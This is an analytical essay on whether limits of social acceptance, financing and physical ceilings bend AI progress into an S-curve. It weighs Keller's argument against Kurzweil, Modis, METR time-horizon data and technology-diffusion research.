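# Social acceptance, financing costs and physical ceilings as limits on technological growth

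## The argument and the terms it uses

A limit to technological growth is anything that slows the improvement or spread of a technology, or holds it at some final level. Such limits matter to forecasts of artificial intelligence because many forecasters assume that AI will keep improving exponentially, meaning that some measure of it multiplies by the same factor in every period. The most dramatic forecasts end in a "technological singularity", a stage at which machines improve faster than people can follow. A common reply is that exponential growth never lasts and that technologies follow an S-curve, which rises fast at first, then steadily, then flattens. Theodore Modis, among others, had made this argument for years before Harry Keller, science editor of the online *ETC Journal*, included a short version in an essay on 1 March 2026.

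### Keller's three limits

Keller first argues that society can accept new technology only so fast, because people learn at a finite rate and feel overwhelmed when change outruns them. His second limit is financing. He argues that new technologies cost a lot to create and market, and that these costs tend to rise overall despite some savings, which reduces the return on investment. Finally, he proposes that every technology has an upper limit, just as only so many transistors fit into a given space. He acknowledges that this last limit is speculation, and his only evidence for it is the transistor comparison.

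Keller calls the combined effect the "Sigmoid Factor" (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). Growth is exponential at first, then linear, and finally slows as it approaches a level it never quite reaches. He believes technology as a whole is entering the linear phase about now, but says he could be off by a decade or two either way.

AI "is software", he writes, that exists inside computer systems, and programmers have trained software for fifty years. Over that time, computers have become larger and faster and algorithms such as neural networks more advanced, but he sees no major leap. He suspects that quick answers have led people to mistake speed for intelligence. He therefore groups AI with the steam engine and the telephone, inventions that changed society deeply without escaping its control.

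Keller does not lay this out in steps, but it comes to something like the following:

1. Every technology meets limits of acceptance, of financing and of physical possibility.
2. Any one of these limits bends exponential growth into an S-curve.
3. AI is a technology like the others.
4. Therefore AI will not show runaway growth, and the singularity is an illusion.

### Ceilings, rate limits and measures of growth

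Premise 1 holds only if all three limits apply to every technology. The evidence for it has to come from the history of how people adopted earlier inventions, from research budgets and from physics. Premise 2 is harder to support because the limits differ in kind.

A ceiling is a level that a quantity can never pass, no matter how much time it has. For example, a cinema with 300 seats cannot seat 301 people at once. A rate limit restricts how fast a quantity can grow but sets no final level. A toll booth that handles at most 300 cars an hour can still let through a million cars in twenty weeks.

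The difference shows up in the equations. Write *x* for the growing quantity and *r* for its growth rate. Exponential growth is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx$$

and a ceiling at level *K* turns this into the logistic equation, the standard formula for an S-curve:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1-\frac{x}{K}\right)$$

Suppose the ceiling is 100 and *r* is 50% a year. At *x* = 1 the quantity grows by almost the full 50% a year. At *x* = 50 it grows by 25%, its fastest growth in absolute terms. At *x* = 99 it grows by half a percent. A rate limit *m* only requires that *dx/dt* stay at or below *m*. Under that limit, *x* grows exponentially until *rx* reaches *m*, and can then keep growing linearly forever.

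As Keller describes it, social acceptance limits the rate of growth, so it can explain the bend from exponential to linear growth but not the flat top. Financing is an intermediate case. If each improvement costs more than the last while budgets stay the same, improvements arrive increasingly far apart, and they stop only when nobody will pay for the next one. The upper limit is the only item on the list that produces a flat top by itself, and Keller claims least for it. Premise 2 is therefore false as it stands.

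This weakens his argument less than one might expect. Linear growth is not runaway growth either, so a firm rate limit would be enough for his conclusion even without a ceiling, provided that it applies to the quantity that is supposed to run away. Whether it does depends on what one measures, and the essay is vague about this. Keller writes that growth would follow a sigmoid "if we had the right metrics", but he does not choose any.

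Writers on the subject measure technological growth in at least four ways. Capability is what a technology can do at its best. One measure of AI capability is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of the longest tasks that a system completes at least half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. Price for performance is how much performance a given sum buys, for example calculations per second for $1,000. Adoption is how many people or organisations use the technology, and how heavily. Economic output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces, including whatever the technology adds.

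These measures can grow at different rates. A laboratory can double the capability of its best model in a year while its customers have barely learned to use the previous one. Acceptance affects adoption first, and economic output through adoption. It affects capability only indirectly, for instance when slow sales leave a company without money for research, or through politics. Keller writes about absorption, the speed at which people and organisations learn to use a technology and rearrange their work around it. Public consent is the willingness of citizens, voters and authorities to permit the building or use of a technology at all. It differs from absorption because a town may understand AI well and still refuse a data centre.

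Keller's list has a more academic relative. Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025), in *Limits to AI Growth*, sort the obstacles to larger AI systems into technical, economic, ecological and social ones, and identify six barriers: diminishing returns, a shortage of training data, weak returns on investment, a shortage of energy, accountability for environmental damage, and organised resistance. They also judge which of these were holding the industry back when they wrote, in January 2025. Performance, data and energy were. Capital was "not yet scarce", and they found social accountability almost absent. By that reckoning neither financing nor public resistance was yet doing much to slow AI, whatever might happen later. (They did not ask about absorption in Keller's sense, though they did cite low rates of genuine business adoption.)

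### The view Keller opposes

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the opposing view its best-known form. He argued that technological progress accelerates through two feedback loops. Engineers use the products of one stage of technology to create the next, as when they design new computers using existing ones. Also, as computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century and found that the growth rate of speed per unit of cost had itself increased, with speed per unit of cost doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

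In Kurzweil's mathematical model, *V* is computing power per unit of cost and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W* and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computation, *N*, also grows exponentially, and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *N* times *V*, then *V* and *W* grow faster than exponentially.

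Kurzweil assumes that the constants of proportionality stay fixed, so a unit of computing adds as much to knowledge late in the process as it did early on, and that *N* keeps growing. The constant linking computing to knowledge falls if ideas become harder to find, and *N* stops growing if returns disappoint investors. In his point about financing, Keller in effect denies one or both assumptions, though he gives no figures for the size of the effect.

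Keller and Kurzweil disagree about S-curves much less than Keller's essay suggests. Kurzweil agrees that every particular method of computing follows one. He even predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019. But he denies that overall progress must level off because each method does. He argues that when one method nears its limit another takes over, so the successive S-curves add up to a continuing exponential. By his count, this had already happened at least four times in computing. Keller's premises don't contradict this. To get from "every technology has an upper limit" to "technology has an upper limit", Keller needs a further premise, that successors run out or arrive too late.

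Kurzweil also doesn't claim that growth can go on for ever. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, and expects this to become an issue within a couple of centuries, but not in this century. Keller reports that the book he read about the singularity assumed unlimited exponential growth, but the 2001 essay doesn't assume this.

Both men tell the story of the inventor of chess, who asks his ruler for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. By the last square the debt is about 18 million trillion grains. Keller uses the story to argue that no such growth can continue. Kurzweil uses it to show how such growth takes people by surprise. In his telling, the ruler owes one large field of rice halfway across the board and has only begun to notice, and computing had reached about that point in 2001, after slightly more than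 32 doublings.

The word "singularity" also causes confusion. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (CITP is a technology policy centre at Princeton University) explains that in mathematics the word applies when the growth rate of a quantity goes to infinity. An exponential never does this because it is finite at every date. Keller objects that mathematical singularities cannot exist in the real world, but Kurzweil says explicitly that growth rates stay finite and that progress will only seem infinitely fast to people with today's minds.

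The older idea behind the word "singularity" is the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which a machine good enough at designing machines builds a better version of itself, which then builds a better one still. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) uses a similar definition, in which self-improving artificial agents quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad rejects the hypothesis because, he argues, its defenders have not supported the growth assumptions it needs.

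Keller also accuses believers in the singularity of moving the goalposts, and events since March 2026 have given him some support. Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk both declared in July that the singularity had arrived, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity only in its "foothills". Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. In October Jack Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, defined it as AI raising the pace of science and technology so much that humans find it hard to keep up. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic and is hardly a neutral witness, but his definition is useful because it starts from the same fact as Keller's first limit, which is that people learn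 slowly. Keller infers that this will hold technology back, while Clark infers that it won't.

Keller's conclusion is interesting only if it rules out the stronger sense, in which AI speeds up its own improvement and leaves human understanding behind. He could accept that change in 2026 was quick and confusing without giving up any of that conclusion.

### Hardware, software and compute

Premise 3 treats AI as one technology. It is at least two, and they may have different limits.

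AI hardware consists of chips, memory, cables, and the data centres that house, power and cool them. AI software is the code and the trained model, a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the model does better on a body of data. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. Training and inference both use compute, the quantity of calculation, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and chips perform trillions of them.

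Bhardwaj and colleagues give figures for the computing power and energy that AI models use. Training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took 16,000 specialised chips, which drew about 27 megawatts at their peak, including cooling. Running a model once takes far less energy than training it. A small model, BLOOMz-7B, would have to be used about 590 million times to match the energy of its training, although a popular service reaches that number quickly. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every 18 months from 1952 to 2010, and about every six months from 2010 to 2022.

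Keller's example of an upper limit, the transistor, is hardware, whereas he describes AI as software. A limit on chips affects software only by limiting compute, and programmers can sometimes get the same performance from less compute by writing better algorithms. Calling AI software may therefore weaken the case for a ceiling. It also complicates the argument that social acceptance limits growth, because, as Kurzweil pointed out, a computer that has learned to recognise speech can pass the skill to any other machine as a download, in seconds. People still have to learn what to do with the machine.

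Good's loop is a more serious objection to premise 3. If AI systems can do a growing share of AI research, then AI can help improve itself in a way that steam engines and Keller's other examples could not. His essay does not answer this objection. The evidence so far is partial. According to Anthropic's own account, which Shivam cites, its Claude models write more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's products. The same account reports large gaps in the models' judgement about which goals to pursue, and says that full self-improvement "is not inevitable".

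### How much the argument is meant to prove

"Growth is limited" can mean that growth ends eventually, that it is slowing now, or that it will stop before AI transforms society. People on both sides switch between these meanings without saying so.

Almost everyone, including Kurzweil and the blogger Scott Alexander, grants that growth ends eventually. But Alexander's May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, adds that an exponential need not flatten just when someone is analysing it. The sceptical Effective Altruism Forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues for an S-curve, but also concedes that a limit which takes hold only after AI has used up the resources of the universe would come too late to matter.

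Keller's claim that growth is slowing now needs data on a stated measure, and he supplies none. METR's time horizon does not support him. Shivam gives a horizon of about four minutes for a leading model of March 2024 and roughly twelve hours by early 2026. Two endpoints cannot show the shape of a curve, but a 180-fold rise in two years is hard to describe as a slowdown. Other measures may look different. Keller's margin of error also matters, because if the linear phase begins two decades later than he thinks, exponential growth continues until about 2046, a year after the date Kurzweil gives for the merging of human and machine intelligence. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a million-fold in two decades.

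The strongest claim is that growth will stop before AI transforms society, because it requires estimating both how high the ceiling is and how much capability a transformation would take. Keller probably does not hold it. He is confident that AI will not take over the world, but he compares any basic change in society to an earthquake, accepts that AI may reduce employment, and recommends a shorter working week, with a universal basic income as the more difficult alternative.

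## What an S-curve can and cannot show about a ceiling

One way to estimate a ceiling is to fit an S-curve to the growth so far and read off the level at which the curve flattens. The physicist Theodore Modis (2012) used this method to argue against Kurzweil in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. Modis attached numbers and dates to several of his forecasts, so we can check how they turned out.

### Reading a ceiling off a curve

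Modis uses the logistic curve, which is the solution of the logistic equation given earlier:

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-a(t - t_0)}}$$

*X(t)* is the size of the growing quantity at time *t*. *M* is the ceiling (*K* in the earlier equation), *a* sets how steeply the curve rises (*r* in the earlier equation), and *t*₀ is the date of the midpoint, when the quantity has reached half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula reduces to an ordinary exponential:

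$$E(t) = M e^{a(t - t_0)}$$

The exponential *E* and the S-curve *X* start out practically identical and diverge as *X* approaches its ceiling. Their ratio is *E/X* = 1 + *e*^(*a*(*t* − *t*₀)). When *X* is at a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the last term equals *p*/(1 − *p*), so *E* exceeds *X* by *p*/(1 − *p*) times the current value of *X*.

| Fraction of the ceiling reached | Excess of the exponential | Ceiling as a multiple of today's level |
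| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 11% | 10 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of 15% between an S-curve and an exponential. (He describes the gaps in his table as fractions of the ceiling, but they are fractions of the current level.) A trend that still looks exponential has therefore covered at most 13% of the way, and the ceiling is about seven times today's level. He also argues that a process that has covered less than 10% of the way cannot have a serious impact on society, just as a seedling below a tenth of the tree's final height is vulnerable to rabbits. In a shorter piece, *There Will Be No Singularity*, he combines these limits to conclude that any trend just beginning to look explosive can still grow by a factor of between 7 and 10. He can't think of one that would be worrying at that size.

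The algebra supports only the lower figure. If a trend still looks exponential, its ceiling is at least 7.7 times today's level, but the equation also allows a ceiling a million times today's level. The upper figure of ten comes entirely from the seedling analogy, which I don't think justifies it, because something's impact depends on its absolute size, not on the fraction of its final size it has reached. A virus that has infected 1% of the world's population has made some 80 million people ill, and it could still infect a hundred times as many.

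Modis's own examples also fall below his limit. He dates the explosive phase of American oil production to the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. His fitted curve was then at 7% of its ceiling, so it still had to rise fourteenfold to reach it.

### Why early data leave the ceiling open

The 15% test also requires the matching exponential, but a forecaster has only the data, and an exponential fitted to those data will reflect part of the slowdown. In the oil example, Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did, so those 92 years of data could not have settled which curve was right. The two curves began to diverge only when the S-curve had reached around 20% of its ceiling.

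The problem gets worse the further away the ceiling is. Suppose two technologies stand at the same level today, one with a ceiling 100 times higher and the other with a ceiling 1,000 times higher. According to the table, the first has fallen 1% behind its exponential and the second 0.1%. To tell them apart, we would have to detect a difference of less than 1% in the latest measurement and an even smaller one in every earlier measurement. Measurements of AI are nowhere near that precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

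Uncertainty about the ceiling matters less for the date of the slowdown than for the final level. Suppose a quantity initially doubles every four months and its growth slows noticeably at 13% of the ceiling. Starting from 1% of the ceiling, it reaches that point after about four doublings, or about 16 months. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about seven doublings, or about 29 months. A tenfold error about the ceiling therefore changes the final level tenfold but shifts the slowdown by only a little over a year.

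In 1994, Debecker and Modis estimated how uncertain a fitted ceiling is by fitting S-curves to simulated data with random errors added. Their rule of thumb was that the ceiling is uncertain by less than 20%, at 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. This is reassuring for curves that are already half complete, but most arguments about ceilings concern curves at an earlier stage.

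Modis's example of a curve in its early stages is world population since the time of Christ. His fit has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, reached around 2700, and he cites the 1994 study for an uncertainty of up to 75% either way at 90% confidence. (He also says the curve had reached 23% of its ceiling, which must be a slip, because six billion is about 0.3% of 1.75 trillion.) But in the same chapter he fits another S-curve to population from 1900 to 2009, which levels off at no more than ten billion. The two ceilings differ by a factor of at least 175, far outside the error estimate. Modis suggests that further S-curves might follow the twentieth-century one, which would reconcile the two ceilings. Even so, the error estimate covers only noise around a single logistic curve, not the possibility that a single logistic curve is the wrong description.

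### How Modis's forecasts turned out

Modis wrote that the internet rush was over, at least for the time being. He said users had levelled off at 72% of the population in the United States and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected them to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years.

That forecast failed by a wide margin. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that counts internet users, estimated that about 5.3 billion people were online in 2022, roughly two thirds of humanity. Even if everyone in the United States and the European Union was online, more than 60% of people elsewhere must have been too. In the United States, Pew Research Center surveys found that more than 90% of adults use the internet.

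Modis qualified his forecast by saying that it was unreasonable to expect the rest of the world to stay at a third forever, and that a new S-curve could begin after a lull of about a decade. Two thirds of humanity being online is therefore compatible with his long-run view, but the number of users roughly doubled during the decade in which he expected little growth.

Modis based his chip forecast on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations of miniaturisation. Three full doublings would multiply the number of transistors per processor by eight, but Modis forecast a smaller increase because he expected growth to slow gradually. His S-curve did not independently support this forecast, because he had constrained the curve to reach a ceiling by the late 2020s.

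Manufacturers now join several chips in one package and quote the total, so a fair check has to compare single chips. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, the newest on Modis's chart, had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, about 30 times as many, although it includes graphics circuits that Poulson lacked. The increase is smaller among graphics chips. Nvidia's largest in 2012 had 7.1 billion, while each of the two chips in its Blackwell package of 2024 has 104 billion, about 15 times as many. Both increases are well above eightfold, so Modis was wrong about how much growth remained. But he was right that growth would slow, since fifteenfold growth in twelve years means a doubling roughly every three years instead of every two (a later section covers the physical and economic reasons).

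He did better elsewhere. An S-curve that he fitted to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and the data up to 1995 followed it, which he credits to society's ability to regulate itself. He also compared two fits to a list of 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet. The exponential fit implied a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. This plainly didn't happen. His logistic fit puts the next milestone in 2033, but deciding what counts as a milestone is so subjective that it is hard to say what would refute it. (Modis himself lists the weaknesses of the data, including a timeline made up of his own guesses.)

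### When one technology takes over from another

Kurzweil thought most of these examples were irrelevant. In his reply, printed with Modis's chapter, he wrote that of course the number of people doing anything will saturate, and that the number of transistors on a chip applies to only one method of computing. He still considered computing speed per unit of cost the measure that matters, and he saw no slowdown in it, because new technologies had kept replacing old ones.

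Modis agrees that S-curves cascade, but argues that the smaller curves together form a larger one, their envelope, which also saturates. Scientists discovered the stable chemical elements in four phases over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the phases together form one large S-curve. He adds that growth is slow as one S-curve takes over from another, while things reorganise.

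Modis also has a method for estimating how far along the envelope a technology is. The smaller S-curves last longest around the middle of the envelope and get shorter towards its end, so shrinking product cycles indicate that a technology is nearing the end of its growth. He applied this to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before its successor appeared, Vista had lasted 57% as long, and Windows 7 would last 53% as long if Windows 8 came out in 2012. He concluded that Windows would be between 69% and 80% exhausted by then, and that its growth would end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor, from 2015 to 2021, longer than XP, so by Modis's method XP was not the midpoint. One can identify the longest cycle, and therefore the midpoint, only after the later cycles have ended.

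The early part of the envelope, like that of any other S-curve, therefore does not show where its ceiling is. Kurzweil, who also accepts an ultimate limit, estimates from the physics of computation that price-performance can still improve by a factor of trillions. He and Modis disagree enormously about how high the ceiling is, and Modis's curves give no reason to prefer Modis's figure.

Whether a cascade produces lulls depends on how its parts combine. Modis stacks each new S-curve on top of the last, so growth slows between them. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, analyse a cascade in which the technologies multiply each other instead:

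$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *x* is time, *k* is the number of technologies and *α* is the interval between their midpoints. Before the first midpoint, each factor grows like *e*^*x*, so the product grows like *e*^(*kx*). Each time a technology saturates, the growth rate falls by about one. With four technologies, the rate goes from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0, so growth slows gradually, without a lull. Exponential growth at a constant rate requires new technologies to replace those that saturate, and no theorem guarantees that they will.

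In his Astral Codex Ten reply to S-curve arguments, Scott Alexander accepts that cascades can end. His example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines. By his account, the last of these, the ramjet, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The lack of will matters more than the ramjet's limit, because NASA's rocket-powered X-15 had flown at twice that speed in 1967, so physics did not set the ceiling on the record. Alexander argues that an engineer and an economist could have predicted the plateau by studying engines and budgets, but not from the shape of the curve.

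He contrasts this with forecasters who expected a trend to bend because it had gone on for long enough. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. Energy forecasters wrongly predicted year after year that solar installations would stop accelerating.

When nobody understands a trend, Alexander suggests defaulting to Lindy's law and expecting the trend to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a probability of *T*/(*T* + *s*) of lasting at least another *s* years. If the current trend in AI began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, the default is to expect about seven more, with a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) that it ends within two. He argues that anyone who expects an earlier end should offer either a model of how AI progress works or a reason to reject the default.

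The default depends on the starting date, though. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts the growth of METR's time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. If one counts from the start of 2024, when the faster pace began, the same formula gives about a 45% chance that this pace would change, in either direction, within two years of Alexander's post. So Lindy's law is a reasonable answer to someone certain that growth is about to stop, but it doesn't support much confidence that growth will continue.

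### Whether AI capability is bending

Most AI benchmark scores cannot show whether a model's ability is nearing a ceiling. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is the percentage that a model gets right, so the score flattens as it nears 100% even if the model's ability keeps rising. Suppose that ability rises by one unit a year, and that the chance of solving a task is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. On a set of equally difficult tasks, the yearly scores could be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, which form an S-curve even though ability rose at a constant rate.

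METR's time horizon avoids this because it has no upper limit in principle. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 12 hours mentioned above in February 2026. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus reports that the figure was about 16 hours by May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He objects that success half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software.

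The time-horizon measure has its own ceiling because METR can only test models on the tasks it has. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the plot ended with Mythos. By then, models had become too capable for the tasks to measure, and the plot had shown no downward bend.

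In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates of time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025, and found that the curve had already passed its midpoint in June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured the error in the horizons themselves, so the few recent models with long horizons dominated the result, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and say they wanted to show that a plateau was plausible, not to prove one.

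A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the midpoint. METR's estimates for mid-2025, where the fit put the midpoint, were around two hours, so the implied ceiling was around four. METR published the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the paper. Noise could explain some of the excess, since the confidence interval began at five hours. So could METR's switch to a larger set of tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours. These explanations are not enough to account for the 16-hour estimate for Mythos. METR had warned of this problem, saying that when only the left side of an S-curve is available, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes".

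Ge and colleagues' other model, the product of S-curves, is harder to dismiss. It gives one curve to the basic language model and another to its training in step-by-step reasoning, with midpoints in November 2024 and June 2026, and predicts a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives. Until about July 2026, its projection was close to METR's exponential. Mythos's time horizon was well above both (doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes gives only about six hours by May 2026), but METR has published no horizons from the period in which the plateau should appear.

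The shape of a growth curve also depends on the units used. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizon grew exponentially, but the horizon curve can bend when the ability curve doesn't, and vice versa.

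The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks on a single scale to get around the limits of any one of them, but its unit has no everyday meaning. Epoch scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 15 points a year it had measured since April 2024. The trend looks roughly like a straight line, which in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that each doubling of the horizon at 80% reliability went with a gain of about five points.

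Growth in Anthropic's own version of the index has even sped up. METR examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks and found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's reasons for caution: the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration also depends on models that the public cannot use. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the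 evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Naam adds that part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

Naam's main objection is that all these measures exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Extrapolations from the indices suggest that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But in data from inside the companies, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. This is the best evidence here for something like a slowdown, but it covers only a few months at one company. Staff may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down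 the success rate. And the data measure usefulness in a particular workplace, where growth could slow because of the work as well as the model.

None of these trends gives a ceiling. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, wrote in his reply to Modis that the critical question is what level of computation and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. If Modis's factor of ten did apply to time horizons, the ceiling would be ten times 16 hours, or 160 hours, which is about a month of full-time work. METR's 2025 paper forecast that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, and that could still happen under such a ceiling.

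## How fast people and organisations take up a technology

A new AI capability changes little until people use it, and Keller's first limit concerns how fast they take it up. This absorption rate can be low even when nobody objects to the technology. A hospital that wants an AI scheduling system still has to connect it to its records, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

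Keller needs to show both that people take up technology slowly and that slow uptake slows the technology. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

### Imitation and falling prices

The standard model of uptake comes from Frank Bass, a marketing scholar who published it in 1969 to forecast sales of household appliances. Let *F* be the share of eventual users who have already adopted a product. Then

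$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

The factor 1 − *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have not yet adopted. The other factor, *p* + *qF*, is the rate at which they adopt. The first part, *p*, covers adoption prompted by advertising, news or curiosity. The second part, *qF*, covers imitation and grows as more people own the product. If *p* is zero, the equation is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1.

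Sultan, Farley and Lehmann averaged 213 published fits in 1990 and got *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 a year. With those values, people initially adopt at a rate of 3% of all eventual users a year. The rate peaks after

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(q/p)}{p+q} = \frac{\ln(12.7)}{0.41} \approx 6.2 \text{ years}$$

By then 46% have adopted, and new users are arriving at a rate of 11% a year. After ten years the share is 81%.

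Bass's basic equation leaves out the product's price and quality. It also treats adoption as a single yes-or-no event, so someone who tries a chatbot counts the same as a company that rebuilds its work around one. The equation therefore describes first use better than it describes absorption.

Adoption can also follow an S-curve without any imitation. Suppose each potential user has a price at which the technology becomes worth buying, and buys it once the actual price falls below that threshold. The economic historian Paul David used this idea in 1966 to explain why farmers in the American Midwest were slow to buy mechanical reapers. A reaper saved more labour on a large farm than on a small one, so it paid for itself only above a certain acreage. He calculated that this acreage fell from about 46 acres of grain to about 35 during the 1850s, which brought in many more farms. (Alan Olmstead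 later objected that farmers could share a reaper, so small farms didn't have to wait.)

To see how thresholds produce an S-curve, suppose the median user would pay at most $1,000, about two thirds of users have thresholds between $500 and $2,000, and the thresholds form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The price starts at $8,000 and halves every year. Adoption then rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% over five years. If the price halves every six months instead, the same rise takes two and a half years.

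We therefore can't tell from an S-shaped adoption curve which process produced it, and the difference matters for Keller. If people adopt by imitation, the pace depends on human contact, and faster engineering may not help much. But if they adopt when the price falls below a threshold, engineering that improves a technology quickly also makes it spread quickly. Most real cases involve both processes.

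### What happened with earlier technologies

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was roughly four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. In later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri, the average lag ranges from 121 years for steam and motor ships to 7 years for the internet.

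Part of this shortening could be an artefact of the data, which end in the early 2000s and so cannot include a fifty-year lag for something invented in the 1980s. But nearly every country was online by then, so the internet's short lag is real.

These lags measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, not how heavily people then use it. Comin and Mestieri estimated intensity of use separately and found that poorer countries had been catching up on arrival while falling further behind on intensity. Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, argued in 2023 against expecting AI to transform the economy soon. They cite this work because differences in intensity explain much of the variation in national incomes in the twentieth century. The faster arrival of new technologies is therefore not evidence that countries absorb them faster.

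David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* describes how factories adopted electric power. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved relatively little. The bigger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

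Owners usually needed a new factory to get those benefits, and few scrapped an old one that still worked. In 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his first central power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. Productivity growth in manufacturing then jumped in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the jump to the motors.

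Factory owners already accepted electricity, but they needed buildings, engineers and cheaper electricity to adopt it, so adoption depended on a price threshold here too. The case supports Keller on how slowly organisations change, but not on the technology itself, since engineers kept improving motors and generators throughout those four decades.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed argument of this kind about AI. It distinguishes between inventing methods, such as a new way to train models, applying those methods in products, and diffusion through society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) further divides diffusion into individuals learning to use a product, which tends to happen slowly but predictably, and organisations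 and laws changing, which often requires many parties to agree and is much harder to predict. It gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

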